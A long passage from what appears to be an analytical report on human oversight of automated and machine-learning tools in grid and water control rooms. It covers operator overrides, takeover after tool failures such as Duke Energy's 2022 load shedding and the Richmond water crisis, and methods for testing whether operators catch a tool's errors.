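Managers may object that operators with this much freedom will raise costs and cancel correct actions. Some evidence for this comes from California, where operators managed with far fewer hour-ahead load adjustments in early 2026 than a year earlier. In Britain, skips appear to cost little and often have other causes. But neither CAISO nor NESO has published how often its operators' overrides were correct.

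A high share of mistaken overrides would not settle whether operators should have the right to overrule. Suppose an optimizer issues 10,000 instructions, of which 1% are wrong, and operators catch 60% of the wrong ones but also cancel 2% of the correct ones. Of their 258 overrides, 198 would be mistaken, but they would still have stopped 60 of the 100 wrong instructions.

| | Overrides | Effect of each | Total |
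|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions stopped | 60 | Saves £50,000 | £3,000,000 saved |
| Correct instructions cancelled | 198 | Costs £2,000 | £396,000 lost |

Overriding saves £2.6 million even though more than three quarters of the overrides are mistakes, so a manager who looked only at the success rate would abolish a valuable right. But if cancelling a correct instruction cost more than about £15,000, the losses would exceed the savings. The company would then have to help operators tell good instructions from bad ones, or allow fewer overrides.

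The objection is much stronger for emergency protection. Suppose an automatic scheme disconnects a power station when a line fails. A needless disconnection costs £50,000, but cancelling a necessary one starts a blackout that costs £50 million. An operator should cancel it only if

probability that the scheme is wrong > 50,000,000 / (50,000,000 + 50,000) = 99.9%.

Nobody can be that certain within a few seconds, so operators should not be able to cancel the scheme once it has started to act. They should be able to disarm it beforehand if a colleague agrees, for instance when a sensor is faulty.

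### Limits on discretion or review afterwards

A company worried about bad overrides can limit them in advance or review them afterwards. If an operator types 5,000 MW instead of 500, a 500 MW limit stops the error before it reaches the market, while a review would find it the next day. Limits are therefore best for actions that could do severe or irreversible harm.

But a limit also blocks good decisions that the people who set it did not anticipate. Wivenhoe's ban on forecast-based releases has this weakness, as did the predefined measures against oscillations before the Iberian blackout. A company that sets limits should therefore say who can lift them at any hour and how quickly that person must answer.

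Review works well for frequent, reversible decisions, such as choosing between two batteries, because each mistake does little harm and a few hundred cases can reveal a habit that a single case would not. For example, operators might add 200 MW to the forecast every evening, which a 500 MW limit would allow, even though demand rarely exceeds the original forecast. Once reviewers notice this, the company can buy reserve openly or correct the forecast.

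Reviewers who know the outcome tend to judge a decision by it. It is fairer to show them only what the operator could see at the time, ask what they would have done, and then reveal the result. They should also review a sample of accepted instructions in the same way. If the company investigates only overrides, operators will learn that accepting instructions is safer for them.

Reviewers need operators to give honest reasons for their decisions, and operators are less likely to do so if those reasons can be used to punish them. Under NERC's standards, operator logs and voice recordings also serve as evidence of compliance, so a company can't promise that a regulator or court will never see them. It can promise not to discipline anyone for a decision that was reasonable given the information available. That promise should apply whether the operator accepted or overrode the forecast, and whether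 or not they followed the procedure, but it should not cover recklessness or a falsified log.

Seqwater's legal protection at Wivenhoe is narrower, since it depends on staff following the manual. Performance figures can also discourage operators from overruling, even without any threat of punishment. For example, holding back a battery for a good reason worsens the figure on NESO's live skip-rate display. The display would be fairer if the operator could mark the skip as a precaution and have it counted separately until someone reviews it.

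## Taking over when the tool or its data fails

An operator can fairly easily override one bad instruction while everything else works, but taking over from a forecast or optimizer that has failed altogether is much harder, especially if the operator's screens show the same bad data.

### The steps of a takeover

An operator who takes over has to notice the failure, stop the tool from acting, and find out the true state of the network. The operator then has to switch to a simpler method, widen the safety margin, tell neighbouring control rooms, and later restore the tool under supervision. A colleague can call the neighbouring control rooms while the operator works on the network, but the tool has to be stopped early or it may undo the operator's changes.

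A failure is hard to notice when the screen still looks normal. PJM describes a state estimator that kept solving with power measurements that had stopped updating. The company that ran it then added alerts for analogue measurements, such as power flows, that haven't updated for 15 minutes and digital ones, such as switch positions, that haven't updated for an hour.

Some failed tools also keep sending instructions. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* includes a case in which a routine model update made an automatic control program send invalid output targets to a company's power plants. Operators should disconnect such a program before they look for the cause. The plants can then hold their last valid output, but only briefly. If demand is rising by 50 MW a minute, 500 MW of reserve lasts ten minutes. The plants' own frequency response should stay on, since it doesn't depend on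 the control room.

To find the true state of the network, the operator needs a source that the fault can't have affected. In *Real-time Assessments Joint FERC ERO Paper August 2021* (2023), ReliabilityFirst asks companies how they tell a data problem from a model problem. One way is to phone the neighbour at the other end of a shared line. If the neighbour's meter reads 400 MW and the operator's screen shows 250 MW, the operator's data are probably wrong. If both meters read 400 MW but the state estimator gives 250 MW, the model is more likely to be wrong.

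The simpler method should be one that the company has prepared in advance. In NERC's *Loss of State Estimator due to Contradicting Information from Dual ICCP Clusters* (2020), operators who had lost their main tools used line outage distribution factors, which give the share of a failed line's flow that moves to each other line:

flow on B after A fails = flow on B + factor × flow on A.

Suppose line A carries 400 MW, line B carries 450 MW, and the factor (the share of A's flow that shifts to B if A fails) is 0.3. If A fails, B will carry 450 + 0.3 × 400 = 570 MW, which is within its 600 MW limit. But the factor changes when other lines are out of service. If it is actually 0.4, B will carry 610 MW and overload. An operator who can't rule this out should allow 40 MW for the error and keep B's predicted flow after the failure to 560 MW, which means taking 10 MW off line B now.

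The same operators asked their reliability coordinator to watch for dangerous overloads until their own tools worked again. This helps only if the coordinator's tools are sound. NERC's *Importance of State Estimator Save Cases and Troubleshooting Guide* (2015) describes another case, in which a company's state estimator failed for 37 minutes and the company checked that its coordinator's estimator was still solving.

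Restoring everything at the same time can cause a second failure. NERC's *Loss of Monitoring Control due to Power Supply Failure* (2019) describes a control centre whose backup generator started correctly, but so many devices drew current at once that they overloaded their circuit breakers. Operators also need to bring software back gradually and under supervision, as they do after an override.

### A solar forecast that stops updating

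Suppose solar output in Britain is 6,000 MW at 10 a.m. and rises by 3,000 MW an hour. The forecast freezes, and the optimizer keeps using 6,000 MW. By 10:30 the real output is 7,500 MW, so other plants are producing 1,500 MW too much. The frequency rises, and operators have to reduce other generation or charge batteries. This requires downward reserve, which operators who plan mainly for shortages may not have. In the afternoon, when solar output falls, the same fault would cause a shortage.

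The error grows by 50 MW a minute. It would reach 250 MW before an alarm set to sound after five minutes, and 750 MW before the 15-minute alert in PJM's example.

The operator has several better options than assuming constant output:

| Method | Estimate for 10:30 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Constant output | 6,000 MW | Ignores the morning rise |
| Recent trend | 7,500 MW | Goes too high as the rise slows towards noon |
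| Clear-sky curve, scaled to the last good reading | 7,500 MW | Assumes that cloud cover stays the same |
| Later hours of the last good forecast | Whatever it predicted for 10:30 | Misses any change in the weather since then |

The clear-sky curve shows how much the panels would produce without clouds. Engineers can calculate it in advance from the position of the sun, so it needs no live data. If it gives 8,000 MW at 10:00 and 10,000 MW at 10:30, clouds were blocking a quarter of the output when the forecast froze, and the estimate for 10:30 is

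10,000 × 6,000 / 8,000 = 7,500 MW.

The trend gives the same estimate at 10:30 but soon becomes unreliable. By noon it would predict 12,000 MW, whereas the scaled estimate would be 9,750 MW if the clear-sky curve reaches 13,000 MW. Operators can also check either method against measured demand, which falls as small solar installations produce more.

The operator then has to hold more reserve, because the substitute is less accurate than the forecast it replaces. Suppose the forecast's errors half an hour ahead normally have a standard deviation of 150 MW, and those of the clear-sky method 400 MW. Covering 99% of cases, as in the Quartz calculation, takes about 350 MW of reserve normally and 930 MW with the substitute, an increase of about 580 MW. With the constant-output assumption, the operator would need about 2,430 MW of downward reserve, made up of the same 930 MW plus 1,500 MW for the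 predictable rise.

If the reserve also covers independent errors in demand and wind with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW, switching to the clear-sky method adds only about 150 MW to the total, because independent errors partly cancel. The 1,500 MW error doesn't cancel, since its direction is known. Operators should therefore correct the estimate first and buy reserve only for the uncertainty that remains.

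They can correct it with a load adjustment that takes another 250 MW off the demand forecast every five minutes. When the solar forecast returns at 10:30 with the right figure, they have to remove the 1,500 MW adjustment before the optimizer's next run, or the grid will be 1,500 MW short.

A similar failure occurred in Australia on 19 August 2025. WattClarity's *AEMO incident report released, on Frequency Spike due to Self-Forecast Vendor glitch* attributes a frequency spike to a fault at a company that supplies self-forecasts, which are plant owners' own predictions of their output. It is unclear whether those forecasts used machine learning. The fallback would be the same either way, but a fault can be harder to notice in a learned forecast. If its satellite images stop updating while its clock keeps running, it may still predict a plausible morning rise in output, because the time of day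 is one of its inputs.

### Duke Energy's load-shedding tool

A tool can also stop halfway through an action. On 24 December 2022, during the winter storm that PJM and others had under-forecast, Duke Energy had too little power for its customers in North and South Carolina. Robertson reports in *Duke Energy* that the company cut off about 500,000 of them, or 11%. An automated tool was supposed to disconnect some circuits, restore them after 15 to 30 minutes and then disconnect others.

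The South Carolina Office of Regulatory Staff's *Inspection and examination report of Duke Energy Carolinas, LLC* describes how the tool failed at both of Duke's local companies.

| Time | Duke Energy Carolinas | Duke Energy Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 6:27 | Tool disconnects 400 MW | |
| 6:50 | | Tool disconnects 600 MW |
| 6:57 | | Tool stops responding as it tries to restore customers, and the company disables it |
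| 7:00 to 7:01 | Tool disconnects another 600 MW | |
| 7:10 | | Control centre requests another 200 MW, which operators disconnect by hand |
| 7:54 | Tool fails on a request for 300 MW more, and the company disables it | |

Operators no longer needed to disconnect customers after about 10 a.m., but they then had to restore circuits by hand. Some customers waited until 4 p.m., and about 5% waited longer. Affected customers in South Carolina lost power for just under three hours on average.

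Operators couldn't simply do the tool's job by hand because it required too many switching operations. INDY Week reported that 234 circuits were off by 6:45. To rotate that many every half hour, operators would have to reconnect 234 circuits and disconnect another 234, a total of 468 operations. If each took one minute, the work would occupy roughly 16 people full time. A manual fallback therefore needs either many more staff or a simpler plan with longer outages.

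Duke had used the tool since 2017 and had tested it as recently as 12 December. But the South Carolina Office of Regulatory Staff found that the tests were simulations with less load than on 24 December. A software update had also caused conflicts with other Duke programs. Duke later installed a fix and tested it, again in simulation. A stronger test would replay all the commands from 24 December on the live software, with the final signal blocked so that the circuits stay connected.

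Duke's tool was ordinary automation, not machine learning. Operators would have much the same trouble taking over from a learned optimizer that controlled hundreds of batteries, because people can't take as many actions as it does. But Duke's operators knew that the tool had stopped. If a learned tool kept running and chose the wrong circuits, the failure would be harder to notice.

### South Australia, 8 February 2017

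Software in South Australia carried out its operators' order to disconnect customers, but disconnected about three times as many as they wanted. This happened during a heatwave, when demand was higher than forecast and wind output was lower. *System Event Report South Australia, 8 February 2017* (2017), by AEMO, the grid company for eastern and southern Australia, lists the events in market time, which is half an hour behind Adelaide time.

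| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:25 | Flow on a link from Victoria exceeds its safe limit, and AEMO has 30 minutes to correct it |
| 18:00 | AEMO concludes that no extra generation can start in time |
| 18:03 | AEMO orders the transmission company to cut demand by 100 MW |
| 18:10 | The local network company, SA Power Networks, begins to disconnect customers, eventually about 300 MW |
| 18:15 | Flow on the link is back within its limit |
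| 18:18 | AEMO confirms with the transmission company that the cut is about 200 MW too large |
| 18:30 | AEMO allows 100 MW back |
| 18:40 | AEMO allows the rest back |
| 19:08 | The transmission company confirms that every customer has power |

About 90,000 properties lost power, 60,000 of them by mistake, according to SBS's *Mistake cut power to SA consumers*. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Price above $5000/MWh* attributes the mistaken cuts to an error in SA Power Networks' load-shedding systems.

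AEMO confirmed the excess within eight minutes of the first disconnections, but took another 22 minutes to allow everyone to be reconnected. Some of that delay was reasonable, because reconnecting 300 MW at once could have overloaded the link again. Preventing the excess would have been better than detecting it quickly. If the cut grew steadily to 300 MW in ten minutes, a rule that stopped the software at 120 MW would have taken effect after four minutes. The rule should add up the load on the disconnected circuits, since total demand also changes for other reasons.

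The load-shedding error didn't involve machine learning, but the same limit would work on a machine-learning tool, because an operator can see that 300 MW is more than 100 MW without understanding how the software chooses circuits. Such faults are hard to find by experience because the software is rarely used. SA Power Networks' *Load shedding* says that the company has not had to shed load since 2017.

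### When the backup fails too

Control rooms keep spare servers and communication links, but these can fail too. AEMO's *Multiple incidents impacting NEM SCADA* (2024) reviewed 18 failures of Australian SCADA systems from 2021 to 2023. Backup systems failed in 16 of them. Five failures set off no alarm, so control room staff had to find the problem themselves. In seven cases, control room staff didn't know about planned work on the system. The review leaves out cases where a working backup prevented an incident, so these figures don't show how often backups fail overall.

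The largest failure left AEMO without SCADA in every region on 24 January 2021, from 15:46 to 16:56 according to WattClarity. Regional transmission companies could still see their own networks and took over keeping them secure. AEMO told the market at 16:33, 47 minutes into the outage (notice reproduced in WattClarity's *Sunday 24th Jan 2021* (2021)). The regional companies' separate view mattered because a real grid fault disconnected 75 MW of generation during the outage (AEMO's *Trip of Multiple Cherry Gardens*).

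A partial fault can be harder to find. In October 2023, a new script connected 81 of about 12,000 control points to the wrong signals, and AEMO could not use automatic frequency control in Queensland. Checking 100 points at random would have had only about an even chance of finding at least one of the 81. Most of the 81 belonged to automatic generation control, so testing every automatic generation control point would have been much more effective.

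In 2025 PJM presented a NERC lesson about a control centre that lost monitoring and control because a replacement satellite clock was 1,024 weeks, or almost 20 years, behind. One of the centre's satellite clocks had failed, and staff replaced it on the third day. Time differences then appeared between workstations. On the fourth day, staff forced the servers to use the new clock, and the servers lost their connections to the grid. To recover, staff disconnected the clock and reconfigured the servers.

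Because the error was a whole number of weeks, the clock could show the right weekday and time with the wrong date. NERC's advice to check both date and time therefore also matters for forecasts. A demand model relying on this clock in mid-August would use a late-December date and could forecast winter demand on a summer day.

Another NERC lesson from 2025, also presented by PJM, covers three communication failures between control centres. In one, data could travel in only one direction, so the servers looked healthy but sent nothing. In another, two servers each acted as the main one and their databases no longer matched, which led to a full restart. Staff moved to alternative control centres, and NERC now recommends having operators at the backup centre even during normal operation. They can take over without travelling there first, and using the backup daily may reveal faults before an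 emergency.

These failures involved networks, clocks and conventional software rather than machine learning, but a machine-learning tool that relied on the same data could have failed too. Such failures still occur. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced new lessons in June about a SCADA failover event and a loss of telecommunications.

### The Richmond water crisis

The tanks and pipes of a water system usually give operators time to respond, but in Richmond, Virginia, an automatic safeguard failed and water flooded the treatment plant. The Virginia Department of Health's *Comprehensive Waterworks Evaluation and Cost Estimate* (2025) reconstructs what happened after the plant lost power at about 5:45 a.m. on 6 January 2025.

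A switch should have connected the plant to a second power line, but it failed. Someone had to start the backup generators by hand, and the night shift had no qualified electrician. The power stayed off for about an hour and 20 minutes. The pumps stopped, but water kept flowing by gravity through the filters into the clearwell, an underground tank for treated water. Battery-powered controls should have closed the valves but did not. The tank overflowed into the rooms that held the pumps and electrical equipment.

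Even a short loss of power can cause such a flood. Suppose the tank has 2,500 m³ of free space and 10,000 m³ an hour flows in. It overflows after 15 minutes, and an 80-minute outage sends more than 10,000 m³ into the building. Once the filter gallery had flooded, staff couldn't close the valves by hand. They concentrated on pumping water out, but the portable pumps were too small for the plant's full flow.

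Operators also had poor information because alarms from the electrical switchgear no longer reached the control room and SCADA showed incorrect data until midnight. The city told residents to boil their water at about 4:30 p.m. The plant returned to normal production on 9 January, and the advisory ended two days later. The advisory affected about 230,000 residents, according to WSLS's *‘Completely avoidable’* (2025).

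The state's investigators blamed the utility's failure to test the battery-powered controls, which were not on the maintenance schedule. They also found that staff had worked around the risk of flooding for decades and come to accept it. The city's own investigation, by the engineering firm HNTB, found a lack of preparation, staffing, training, leadership and operating procedures (WTVR's *Richmond releases final water crisis report, reveals new information* (2025)). The two explanations are compatible, because working valve controls could have stopped the flood without anyone acting, and a trained electrician might have restored power sooner.

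The Richmond failure did not involve machine learning, and a better demand forecast would not have helped. Like a grid operator whose optimizer fails, Richmond's staff had to take over with wrong data and little practice. But they also had to reach equipment that was flooding, so a manual override on a screen would have helped little. The state recommended more automation, including generators that start automatically and valves that close whenever the power fails. Removing automation to keep people in charge would have made this failure more likely.

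### Rehearsing and measuring a takeover

A company can rehearse the frozen solar forecast on the simulator it uses for manual practice. The instructor freezes the forecast during a morning rise without saying when, and leaves the rest of the screen working. Later exercises can add a failed telephone line or a wrong measurement. The team should continue each exercise until the forecast is back in use, because operators may handle the failure well and then forget to remove their load adjustment.

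Larger exercises can test cooperation between companies. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC held its latest continental exercise, GridEx VIII, in November 2025 and published the lessons in March 2026. The exercise concentrates on cyber and physical attacks, which can also cut off an operator's data.

Companies need to test their real backup systems, but other work during a test can interrupt monitoring and control. NERC's *Preventable SCADA/EMS Events* found insufficient testing of backup sites, as well as test systems that differed from the live ones. NERC's *Control Network Communication Path* (2015) describes a company that moved its SCADA to a backup data centre for a test. Support staff then began maintenance there, and the extra traffic filled the communication link, so one control centre lost monitoring and control for about 39 minutes. Companies should therefore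 postpone other work until the test is over and the main system is back in service.

Three measurements show whether a team is improving:

- **Time to notice** runs from the start of the fault, not from the alarm, until someone in the control room recognises it.
- **Time to stable manual control** runs from the start of the fault until the network comes back within its limits and stays there. For the solar example, a company might require an imbalance below 200 MW for 15 minutes.
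- **Errors made** include wrong instructions, missed calls, customers cut off needlessly and adjustments left in place after the tool returns.

Suppose the forecast freezes at 10:00, the operator notices at 10:06, and the imbalance falls below 200 MW at 10:19 and stays there until 10:34. The time to notice is six minutes and the time to stable control is 19 minutes. These times can be judged against external deadlines. According to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, NERC's standards require a real-time assessment of the grid at least every 30 minutes. Australia limits each outage of dispatch data to 30 minutes.

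The limit for a fast-changing forecast should be much shorter. If nobody corrects the solar error, the surplus energy after T hours is

½ × 3,000 × T² MWh.

The surplus is about 94 MWh after 15 minutes and 375 MWh after 30, so taking twice as long quadruples it.

Companies should record the same times in real incidents. AEMO's market notice of January 2021 shows when it told others about the failure, but its operators may have noticed much earlier. Without a separate record of when they noticed, an investigator can't tell whether the control room needs better alarms or faster communication.

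## Testing whether operators catch the tool's mistakes

A rehearsed takeover shows whether a team can cope when a tool stops working. A company also needs to know what its operators do when the tool is running normally but gives a wrong recommendation. Records from ordinary shifts reveal little about this, because wrong recommendations are rare and the ones operators accept may go unnoticed.

### Why the override rate is not enough

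Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. Operators refuse 6 of the wrong ones and about 50 (5%) of the 990 correct ones, so the override rate is 5.6%. Only 6 of the 56 refusals, about 11%, are justified, and operators accept the other 4 wrong recommendations.

Other control rooms could have the same override rate with very different results:

| | Wrong recommendations refused | Correct recommendations refused | Share of refusals justified | Errors that pass |
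|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 0 | 56 | 0% | 10 |
| Room B (the example above) | 6 | 50 | 11% | 4 |
| Room C | 10 | 46 | 18% | 0 |

Operators in room A give no protection against the tool's mistakes. Those in room C catch every one, but more than four fifths of their refusals are wrong.

A company needs two separate rates:

catch rate = wrong recommendations refused / all wrong recommendations

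false refusal rate = correct recommendations refused / all correct recommendations.

A test should measure both the share of errors that operators catch and the share of correct recommendations that they refuse. An operator who refused 60% of recommendations at random would catch about 6 of the 10 errors, but would also refuse 594 of the 990 correct recommendations. Room B's operators also catch 60% of errors but refuse only 5% of correct recommendations, so they can clearly tell good recommendations from bad ones, though not reliably.

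To calculate the catch rate, the company has to find the errors that operators accepted. If reviewers in room B checked 100 of the 944 accepted recommendations at random, they would have a 64% chance of missing all four errors. It is more practical to put known errors into a simulator and see who notices them.

### The GridOptions study

Researchers have tested TenneT's GridOptions with the operators who use it. The tool suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines by changing how they connect at substations, which is much cheaper than paying power stations to change their output. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covered nine substations in the Dutch 110 kV grid. Operators check the next day's forecasts for overloads every evening, and the tool has about an hour to help them. It quickly approximates the flows for every substation arrangement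 within its scope, then selects about 20 to 30 plans for the day. Some keep the lines less heavily loaded, and others need less switching. TenneT's operational power-flow software then recalculates the selected plans, and the operator chooses one.

Offering an operator many plans helps them avoid a bad one, but it protects much less against a bad input, because all the plans rely on the same forecasts and grid model.

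In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested the tool individually with all eight senior operators who used it, in the control room. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks while the researchers noted whether they needed help. Four needed none, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task. Three of the eight then used the tool freely on larger tasks and rated it.

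| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69 | 8 |
| Usability | 92 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

The researchers chose two of the three participants because they had done very well on the first tasks. The third had done less well but gave similar ratings. The trust questionnaire was mostly about AI tools in general. Operators were not very familiar with these tools and were neutral about relying on them, but thought AI could help with their work.

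These are good results for a new tool, but Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that no trial included poor advice. The task score shows that operators could navigate the screens, but not whether they would have rejected a bad plan. The researchers suggest adding trials with poor advice, and note that a more stressful situation might also change the results.

The only step that operators sometimes skipped was opening the drawing that shows the exact switching actions, because they already knew which ones were needed. Skipping it saves time on a familiar plan, but the drawing is also where they would see an unexpected action.

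*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes a more interactive design, based on two think-aloud sessions with TenneT operators. Operators could fix part of a plan and ask the software to optimise the rest. The day before, they could also test a plan made for one weather forecast against another, which would expose a plan that works only if the first forecast is right. But when a line fails in real time, the software would be designed to offer a single plan that operators can adopt quickly, leaving them fewer alternatives to compare when they have the least time to check. If TenneT builds this design, the real-time mode most needs a test of whether operators catch wrong advice.

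### Experiments in simulated control rooms

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American research centre, published a broader method a few years earlier and tried it on one person. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, studied ACAT, an early neural-network tool that recommends how to prepare a grid for the loss of a line or transformer. The participant solved seven problems on a simulated grid, each with and without the tool. The researchers measured the time taken, the changes made to the grid, any grid limits still violated, and the participant's heart rate, workload and trust.

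The participant was slower with ACAT on four of the seven problems, but the overall difference could easily be due to chance. One problem took almost twice as long with the tool, although the participant had already solved it without it. The participant spent part of the extra time checking the recommendation. The second solution required about half as much change to the grid as the first, either because ACAT helped or because the participant had seen the problem before.

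ACAT recommended disconnecting customers too often, and the participant solved all seven problems without disconnecting any. The participant did reject poor advice, but it was easy to reject because operators already treat disconnecting customers as a last resort. A mistake such as moving 50 MW to the wrong one of two similar power stations would be harder to notice.

The pilot also shows why a test has to score the final action. On one problem, the participant found a complete solution in a trial simulation, then left out a step when carrying it out on the console that represented the real grid, confident that fewer actions would be enough. Some violations remained, but a test that scored only the trial solution would have recorded a success.

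A single participant can't show how operators in general would behave, and ACAT was far from ready for use. For example, it identified substations by number, although operators know them by name. The method of combining times, results, questionnaires and interviews is more useful today than the scores.

Larger experiments used a simulated chemical plant. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups totaling 47 participants. Both groups had written procedures on screen, and one also had an AI system that named the likely cause of a fault and suggested what to do, including exact control settings. Participants dealt with three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each.

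| Measure | Group with AI advice, compared with the other group |
|---|---|
| Reaction and recovery times | Shorter |
| Number of alarms | Lower |
| Reported workload | Lower |
| Situational awareness | Lower |
| Recovery of the plant and consequences of the fault | About the same |
| Overall performance | Lower |

The paper's abstract reports better situational awareness, but the comparison between the groups found the opposite. The result for overall performance is also hard to interpret, because the paper defines performance in one place by recovery time, on which the AI group did better, and in another by how correctly participants stabilised the plant.

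The lower awareness is worrying because people need to understand a plant to recognise bad advice about it. However, the experiment didn't test whether participants could recognise bad advice. Abbas and colleagues assumed that the AI's suggested settings were the best possible and counted any departure from them as an error. This is a sensible way to measure how closely people follow good advice, but it would also count it as an error if a participant corrected one of the AI's mistakes.

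Eye tracking showed that some participants relied on the AI's suggestions while others compared them with the written procedures. In a test with wrong advice, it could also show whether an operator who accepted a bad plan had looked at the measurement that contradicted it. If the operator hadn't looked, the measurement may need a better place on the screen; otherwise, the operator may need training in what it means. Behavioural data may also be useful. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) studied how well such data predict whether an operator will respond correctly to an alarm.

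Features of a screen other than AI advice can also affect awareness. *Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures* describes an experiment in which 46 participants followed alarm procedures on paper or on a screen. Those with paper preferred it and had slightly better situational awareness. A company that introduces a new display and AI advice together therefore can't tell which of them changed its operators' awareness. It should compare the new display with and without the advice, as Abbas and colleagues did.

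### Effects that appear after months

A test in the first week may not predict how operators will use a tool a year later, because by then they may have learned which recommendations to distrust, or they may have stopped checking. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials, mostly in medicine, of algorithms that help people make decisions. Only 51 of the trials dealt with the effects of repeated use.

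They define four effects that a trial should separate. Suppose operators who have never had a tool make the right decision in 90% of cases. With the tool, they are right in 95% of cases at first and 92% after a year. If the company then takes the tool away, they are right in 86%.

| Effect | Comparison | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against no use | +5 points |
| Habituation | Long use against first use | −3 points |
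| Global | Long use against no use | +2 points |
| Skilling | Loss of the tool after long use against no use | −4 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A company that tested its operators only in the first week would expect a five-point improvement but eventually get only two. It would also miss the loss of skill, which would appear only when the tool failed.

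Wang and Baiocchi would measure all four by randomly choosing some people to have the tool throughout and others never to have it. The rest would start or stop using it at different times. Their method assumes that one person's decisions don't depend on whether a colleague has the tool, which is unrealistic for operators who share a shift. A control room would have to assign whole shift teams instead. With only five or six teams, the result would be very uncertain, so several companies would need to run the same trial and combine their data.

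### A practical test plan

A single company can learn a good deal without a full trial. It can start by running the tool silently beside current practice, recording its recommendations but hiding them from operators. Engineers then check how often the tool is wrong and under what conditions. The developers of the speed-limit program on Interstate 24 already do something similar with each new version. If engineers find 10 errors in 1,000 recommendations, the true rate could plausibly be from 5 to 18 in 1,000. The silent period also provides a record of what operators do without the tool, for later comparison.

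The next step is to insert known errors in a simulator. These should include errors like those found in the silent period and rarer ones that could do serious harm.

| Inserted error | Evidence available to the operator | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| The tool treats a disconnected line as in service | The circuit breaker is open on the SCADA screen | Refuse the plan and correct the tool's model of the grid |
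| The tool uses a line limit of 900 MW instead of 600 MW | The operating manual gives 600 MW | Refuse any plan that exceeds 600 MW, and report the wrong limit |
| A wind measurement has stopped changing | Output at nearby wind farms is falling | Use another forecast and hold more reserve |
| The tool assumes a battery has 100 MWh left when it has 10 MWh | The battery's own charge reading | Choose another unit for the evening peak |

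Each error in the test needs evidence that the operator could find in the time available, or the test measures luck. An error counts as caught only if the operator refuses or corrects the recommendation before it would have done harm.

Errors must also be rare in the test. If half the recommendations are wrong, operators will check every one far more carefully than on a normal shift. With one error in 50 recommendations and a recommendation every two minutes, an operator gets an error every 100 minutes. Presenting 30 errors then takes 50 hours of simulator time, or five hours each for ten operators. Operators should know that the company runs such tests, but not which sessions contain errors.

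Some operators should face the same situations without any recommendation. Suppose 95% of these operators notice a coming overload, but only 70% of the others do when the tool wrongly shows the line as safe. The 25-point difference directly measures automation bias. If only 70% of each group notice it, the tool isn't the cause, and the company should look at the display or the training.

Once the tool is in service, the company can compare the results of real overrides with what would have happened without them. This is fairly simple for a demand forecast, because adjusting the forecast hardly changes what customers use. For a dispatch or switching plan, engineers have to simulate the plan the operator rejected. A simulation can compare two actions in the same situation, whereas NESO's causal analysis of skips tried to estimate the effects of different conditions from past data.

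Engineers should first simulate the action the operator took and compare the result with what happened. Suppose the operator refused a switching plan and reduced a power station's output instead, and the busiest line then carried 97% of its limit. If the simulation of that action gives 96%, it is accurate to about one percentage point in this case. If the simulation of the refused plan gives 104%, the refusal was justified. A result of 100% would be within the simulation's error, so the engineers should record it as uncertain.

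The company has to repeat the tests when the tool changes. Wang and Baiocchi's method assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout a trial. A new version may remove errors operators have learned to expect and introduce others they haven't seen. But a full 50-hour test after every monthly update would take 600 hours a year. A faster approach is to run the new version on saved inputs from the past year first. If it changes 200 of 10,000 recommendations, engineers can examine those 200 and use any new errors in a shorter operator test. A new screen layout needs an operator test even if the recommendations stay the same, because it can affect what operators notice.

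### How many tests are enough

A clean result in a small test is weaker evidence than it looks. If operators miss a share m of errors, and the tests are independent, the chance that they miss none in n tests is

(1 − m)ⁿ.

If operators miss 10% of the tool's mistakes, they will still catch every mistake in a set of 30 tests about 4% of the time, since 0.9³⁰ = 0.042. Thirty tests without a miss therefore can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 10% at the usual 95% confidence level.

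| Tests without a miss | Highest miss rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If each of TenneT's eight operators had faced one bad plan and rejected it, the true miss rate could still have been as high as 31%. With 30 tests, the highest plausible miss rate would be 9.5% if operators missed none of the bad plans and about 15% if they missed one.

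Even these figures are too optimistic if the tests are alike. Thirty tests on three operators are a better measure of those three than of the whole control room, and 30 tests with frozen wind measurements show little about whether operators would notice wrong line limits. The company should spread the tests over different operators, times of day and types of error. It should also report the results for each type, because an average catch rate of 90% could include a dangerous type of error that nobody ever notices.

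The miss rate a company can accept depends on how much harm one of the tool's errors could do. If 10 in 1,000 recommendations are wrong and operators miss 10% of these, one error in every 1,000 recommendations reaches the grid. That may be acceptable for a tool that chooses between two batteries, but not for one that can start a blackout with a single error.

### What a log must keep

To score an override or investigate an accident, an engineer has to reconstruct what the tool did and what the operator could see at the time. The pilot at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory logged which equipment the participant changed, the new settings, and when the participant updated the simulation. In a working control room, the log also has to record what the tool did.

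| What to keep | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The inputs exactly as the tool received them, with their times | Someone may have corrected the measurements or forecasts since |
| The version of the model, its settings and its limits | The current version may give a different answer |
| Every option the tool offered, with its predicted results | The operator may have had a better choice |
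| What the screen showed, including active alarms | The operator can't be expected to act on hidden information |
| When the operator opened, changed, accepted or refused the recommendation, and why | The times show how long the operator had to check it |
| The commands sent, who or what sent them, and how the equipment responded | A correct command may have failed to reach the equipment |

Some tools give different answers to the same inputs. GridOptions, for instance, randomly weights each objective when it searches for plans. The log for such a tool must include the random numbers, or the starting value that generates them. Otherwise, an engineer who reruns the tool may get different plans and be unable to check how it produced the original ones.

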